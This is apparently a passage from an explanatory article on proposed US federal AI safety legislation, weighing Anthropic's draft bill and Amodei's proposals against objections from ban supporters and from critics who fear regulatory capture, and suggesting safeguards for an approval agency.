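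The draft bill that became public in October allowed the government to block a model only when it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico reported that the companies could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

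Charlie Bullock of the policy organization LawAI likes Amodei's essay but says Anthropic should be judged on its actions. He points out that the October draft, the only federal bill the company had supported, did not attempt what the essay describes. As a test, he suggests that someone write the strong bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so Congress may soon be able to learn whether the company would support such a bill.

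Passing it would be difficult. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat supported it. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House.

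80,000 Hours therefore recommends starting with measures that both parties like. One would bar companies from training more powerful models until they fixed the weaknesses that could let China steal their current ones. This would be a binding if-then commitment on a single danger, and would not require agreement on how to measure intelligence.

### Objections from supporters of a ban

Some critics think no threshold should let a company continue. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation, with no fixed end date. Sanders compared the industry to a car racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and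 Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, argue that judging models one at a time will fail because scientists cannot reliably determine what a model could do in future. They say companies would then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI also thinks Amodei's rules would let progress accelerate dramatically.

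If Westover and Sheffield are right about testing, an agency will sometimes approve a dangerous model, and its approval may make other people less careful. That is a serious argument for putting the burden of proof on the company and stopping well short of the feared ability. But even a ban on AI that surpasses people needs a threshold, because somebody must decide which models it covers, and developers would argue about the last model that was allowed. A ban can use a cruder measurement if its threshold is far below the danger, although it will then prohibit some safe models.

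The disagreement is largely about how the harm from approving an unsafe model compares with the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. Someone who thinks a single mistake could be irreversible, and that nobody yet knows how to avoid one, has little reason to accept any system for approving models.

### Objections from critics who fear capture

Other critics fear that the agency would end up serving the companies it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

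Hot Air argues that the available evaluators share funding and personal ties with Anthropic, so mandatory outside testing would give the company influence over its rivals. The field is small, and the worry about independence is reasonable. But at least one evaluator, METR, has publicly criticized how Anthropic described the acceleration of its research.

Hot Air also relays a complaint that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft legislation is only 1 per cent of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train today's frontier models, so the rules could catch much smaller developers. The number does look out of date as a measure of the frontier. Anthropic's June framework largely avoided the problem by adding the conditions on revenue and research spending. Whether a law burdens small companies would depend on Congress keeping them.

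Amodei answered the general charge in August, after the investor David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licenses. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, and that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on what it contains. He is right that exemptions can protect newcomers from the cost of compliance, but they do less for a company that outgrows its exemption and then has to meet standards its rivals helped write.

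Congress could reduce the danger of capture without giving up outside approval. It could charge all frontier developers a fee and let the agency assign and pay the evaluators, so that no company chose its own. It could bar agency staff and evaluators from owning shares in the companies they assess, and from working for them for a few years afterwards. It could also require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it loosened a threshold, and let a state or an independent scientist challenge the decision in court. A small developer that believes a threshold is too strict should have the same right to appeal.
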